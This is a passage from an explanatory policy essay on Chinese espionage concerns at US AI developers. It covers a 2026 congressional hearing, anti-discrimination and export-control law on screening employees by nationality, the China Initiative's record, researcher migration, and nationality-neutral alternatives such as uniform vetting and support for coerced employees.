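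The percentages are invented, and a real intelligence service could concentrate on whoever kept access. China's services have recruited Americans before, including Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom a jury convicted in 2018 of passing secrets to a Chinese agent. At the June hearing, Shedd acknowledged that several people with no Chinese background had spied for China, including some from the CIA. But he also said China leans on ethnic Chinese people because it often has more ways to reach them.

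Michael Lucci, who runs State Armor, a group that advises American states on foreign threats, told the same hearing that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't care which passport an ethnic Chinese person holds. But counting people by ancestry instead of citizenship would be far more discriminatory and would still provide very little information about any individual.

### The June 2026 hearing

Shedd described a campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic partnerships and investment. He put the cost at about $600 billion a year. That figure should be read with caution, because Representative Greg Stanton cited an FBI range of $225 billion to $600 billion that also includes counterfeit goods and pirated software. Shedd wanted companies to identify their most valuable secrets, protect them with strong defences, and give security chiefs a place among senior executives. He didn't ask Congress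 for broad new rules on companies.

John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, accepted that Chinese espionage is a real threat. He asked Congress to base its policies on specific evidence of conduct instead of ancestry, to stop treating paperwork errors as crimes, and to train investigators to tell open research from secrets. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," he said (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

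Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, confronted Lucci over a social media post in which Lucci had called for the government to strip citizenship from what he estimated were 1.5 million people born in a US Pacific territory and raised in China. Khanna called him a racist. Lucci, whose wife and children are of Chinese descent, rejected the charge and said he meant people with almost no connection to the United States. The exchange shows how easily a discussion of espionage can turn into an argument about who counts as a loyal American.

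The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, agreed with Khanna that policy should distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese Americans. Employers have to make that distinction one person at a time, which is difficult in practice.

### The law an employer has to follow

#### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin, which broadly means where a person or their ancestors come from. The law covers assignments and promotions as well as hiring, so keeping engineers off a project because they were born in China can violate it. Title VII doesn't list citizenship as a protected characteristic, but *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025) explains that employers can't use citizenship as a way to discriminate by national origin. A rule against Chinese citizens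 would be hard to defend, since most of the people it excluded would have been born in China.

An immigration statute also bans discrimination based on citizenship status in hiring and firing. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), the ban protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The ban doesn't cover people on ordinary work visas, but Title VII still protects them from discrimination based on national origin.

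Both laws make exceptions for the government's security rules. Employers may turn away someone who doesn't meet the national-security requirements that Title VII recognises, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1606.5 Citizenship requirements* (2014). The immigration statute lets employers require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract calls for it. A developer can therefore reserve a classified Pentagon project for US citizens if its contract requires this.

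A letter from two senators is none of these things. If a company had closed its weights team to all PRC nationals because it thought Congress would approve, a truthful answer to the senators' sixth question, about closed roles, might have been evidence against the company. In their fifth question, the senators asked how the number of PRC nationals had changed, which gives a company that wants to please them a reason to reduce that number.

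#### Export controls are not an excuse

The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says that export controls contain no hiring requirements, although some employers have assumed the controls let them hire only Americans. Under the deemed-export rule, an employer may need a licence for someone on a work visa, but the rule doesn't make anyone ineligible for a job. The department advises employers to limit export-related checks of immigration status to jobs that involve controlled items, and to keep them separate from the check that a new employee may work in the United States.

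Until at least September 2021, General Motors made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, according to the Justice Department. For almost two years it also combined its export check with its check on permission to work, and so demanded documents that new employees didn't have to provide. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, retrain its staff and accept monitoring to settle the discrimination claims (Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023)).

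The case also shows why the senators' fifth question is hard to answer. A company knows the citizenship of workers whose visas it sponsors but may not know that of permanent residents. To count every PRC national, it would have to ask permanent residents for much the same information that General Motors demanded. A voluntary, anonymous survey would be safer but less accurate. Companies also have less reason to ask now that BIS has removed model weights from its control list.

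#### How much enforcement to expect

The Justice Department's priorities have changed. In 2023 it sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly used export controls as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. In February 2025 the department moved to drop the case, according to Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025). Some of the department's recent settlements concern employers that prefer foreign workers. For example, the recruiter TekisHub agreed to pay $200,000 over job searches limited to people with H-1B work visas (Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Fines Tech Company $200,000 for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*).

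The export-control guidance is still in use, though. The Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* records that in March 2026 a Miami manufacturer agreed to correct its description of who counts as a "U.S. person". In another case, a naturalised citizen received $5,600 in back pay after alleging that a staffing company had withdrawn a job offer after she showed it her naturalisation certificate. Nervous employers can evidently harm American citizens as well as foreigners. Workers can also bring their own claims, so a developer shouldn't rely on the government's lack of interest.

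### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that focused on one country, from November 2018 to February 2022. In 2020 a senior official told all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or theft, according to the written *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026). The instruction was poor because nobody knew whether every district had such a crime to prosecute.

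Yang cites a 2021 count by MIT Technology Review, which found 77 cases. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law prosecutors later used against Ding. Almost 90% of the defendants in cases the department publicised were of Asian descent. By the magazine's count, only about a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted by then, partly because some defendants were in China and never came to trial.

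The magazine put the share of the Initiative's cases that concerned research paperwork, such as undisclosed links to a Chinese university, at about 30%. Yang overstates it by saying they were the vast majority of the remaining cases. These cases still caused much of the damage to the Initiative's reputation. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of hiding ties to a Chinese university.

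The Initiative also had successes. Two months after Hu's acquittal, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets. Investigators caught him by tracking his approach to one engineer at GE Aviation, which they could have done without a campaign aimed at a whole country's scientists.

Yang also cites research by Andrew Kim on earlier prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants from 1996 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. This increase alone proves little about bias, because thefts for China may have increased too. More worryingly, defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have their charges dropped, or be convicted only of a minor false-statement offense. If prosecutors were following the evidence, they should not have had so many more weak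 cases against one group.

Prosecutors brought weak cases under other laws too. In 2014 federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a National Weather Service hydrologist, of using a stolen password to copy data from a government database on dams. When investigators asked when she had last seen a former classmate, she answered, "I think 2011." It had been 2012, so prosecutors also accused her of making a false statement. They later dropped all the charges, but her employer moved to fire her.

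Prosecutions like these can make it harder to catch actual spies. Yang reports that faculty members at the University of Cincinnati said FBI agents had visited them at home and asked them to inform on Chinese colleagues. An engineer who has heard such stories may hesitate to tell the FBI that someone is threatening her family.

### Who might leave

Khanna told the June hearing that 38% of top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin. He gave no source, but the figure matches an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo, based on researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. MacroPolo counted researchers as being of Chinese origin if they earned their first degree in China, so its figure includes many who have since become American citizens. It doesn't show what share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff is Chinese.

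Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), used the addresses on scientific papers to track where researchers worked, and found a steady increase in scientists of Chinese origin moving from the United States back to China. They also surveyed about 1,300 such scientists at American universities, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The China Initiative probably contributed, but growing research budgets in China and the pandemic could also explain some of the departures.

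Top AI researchers seem to have been more likely to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. The China Initiative therefore didn't cause a mass departure among them, though the study ended before the June 2026 order that locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of its newest models.

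The greater loss may be people who never come to the United States, since a count of departures doesn't include them. MacroPolo estimates that the share of the world's top AI researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Much of that change reflects the growth of AI research in China rather than American suspicion, but it makes it easier for a talented graduate in Beijing to turn down an American job and still have a career in AI.

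### The proposal to ban Chinese nationals from national laboratories

Some senators want to go further than asking about nationality. On January 13, 2026, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from the sites, information and technology of the department's 17 national laboratories. The senators were worried about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses the laboratories for AI research.

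In the letter, reproduced in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), the senators said the laboratories approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. They argued that vetting can't solve the problem because there are too many people to check, and because China hides their links to the Communist Party and can pressure scientists who don't work for the state.

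These are serious objections to relying on background checks alone, but the first also supports hiring more investigators, or checking people in the most sensitive jobs before others. The senators wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", which is a much stronger claim than their point that the state can compel some of them.

In June, Senators Cotton and Mike Lee complained that the Energy Department had not substantially reduced Chinese scientists' access to its laboratories. Their letter cited about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees in fiscal 2025 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). These numbers show how much the laboratories rely on Chinese scientists, but not how many of them work with anything secret. In one of their six questions, the senators asked how many had access to controlled technology or other sensitive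 research. Their bill to restrict access was still in committee, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

The government can restrict access to its own laboratories more freely than an AI company can restrict its jobs. If the Energy Department wrote a similar ban into its contracts with AI developers, the immigration statute's exception for government contracts could apply to those developers as well. Before the department adopted such a clause, Congress should want to know how many useful researchers it would exclude.

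### Alternatives to screening by nationality

A developer can apply the same checks to everyone in a sensitive role, regardless of nationality. An engineer born in Ohio and one born in Shanghai would both answer questions about debts, outside jobs and contacts with foreign officials before getting access to the weights. These checks would be more likely than a nationality rule to catch someone like Mallory, and they fit the law better. A uniform check can still break Title VII if it excludes far more people of one national origin without a good business reason. Rejecting everyone with parents abroad would probably fail that test. Asking about foreign relatives in order to offer help is easier to justify, provided the answer doesn't decide who gets the job.

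Monitoring employees' behaviour targets espionage more directly than asking about their nationality. A company can look for unusual downloads, undisclosed employers, or badge swipes that don't match a person's location. Closer monitoring caught the departing researcher described by The Cipher Brief, if that account is accurate. Monitoring can become discriminatory if analysts investigate an alert about a Chinese employee and dismiss the same alert about anyone else. A company could test for this by hiding names and nationalities when analysts first review an alert. Even fair monitoring will miss secrets that employees memorise.

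The person under threat is often the best source of information about coercion. Suppose officials visit an engineer's mother in Shanghai and ask what her daughter is working on. The engineer will be reluctant to tell her employer if she expects to lose her access, and even more so if she is on an H-1B visa, because if she loses her job she will usually have only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. The company could promise that a report made in good faith won't lead to dismissal. It could also move her temporarily to other work at the same pay and find her a lawyer before she speaks to the FBI.

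Companies can't protect researchers' relatives in China, but the government could help some families. Yang suggested changing immigration law so that researchers can more easily become citizens and bring relatives to the United States. This would reduce China's leverage but not eliminate it, because few people can or want to move every relative they care about.

Grassley and Banks could have directly asked each company how many employees had reported pressure from a foreign government, what the company did for them, and whether any lost their jobs or access afterwards. A company could answer in private without counting its employees by nationality. If it had hundreds of employees with family in China and had never received a report, the senators would have reason to ask whether its staff felt safe making one.
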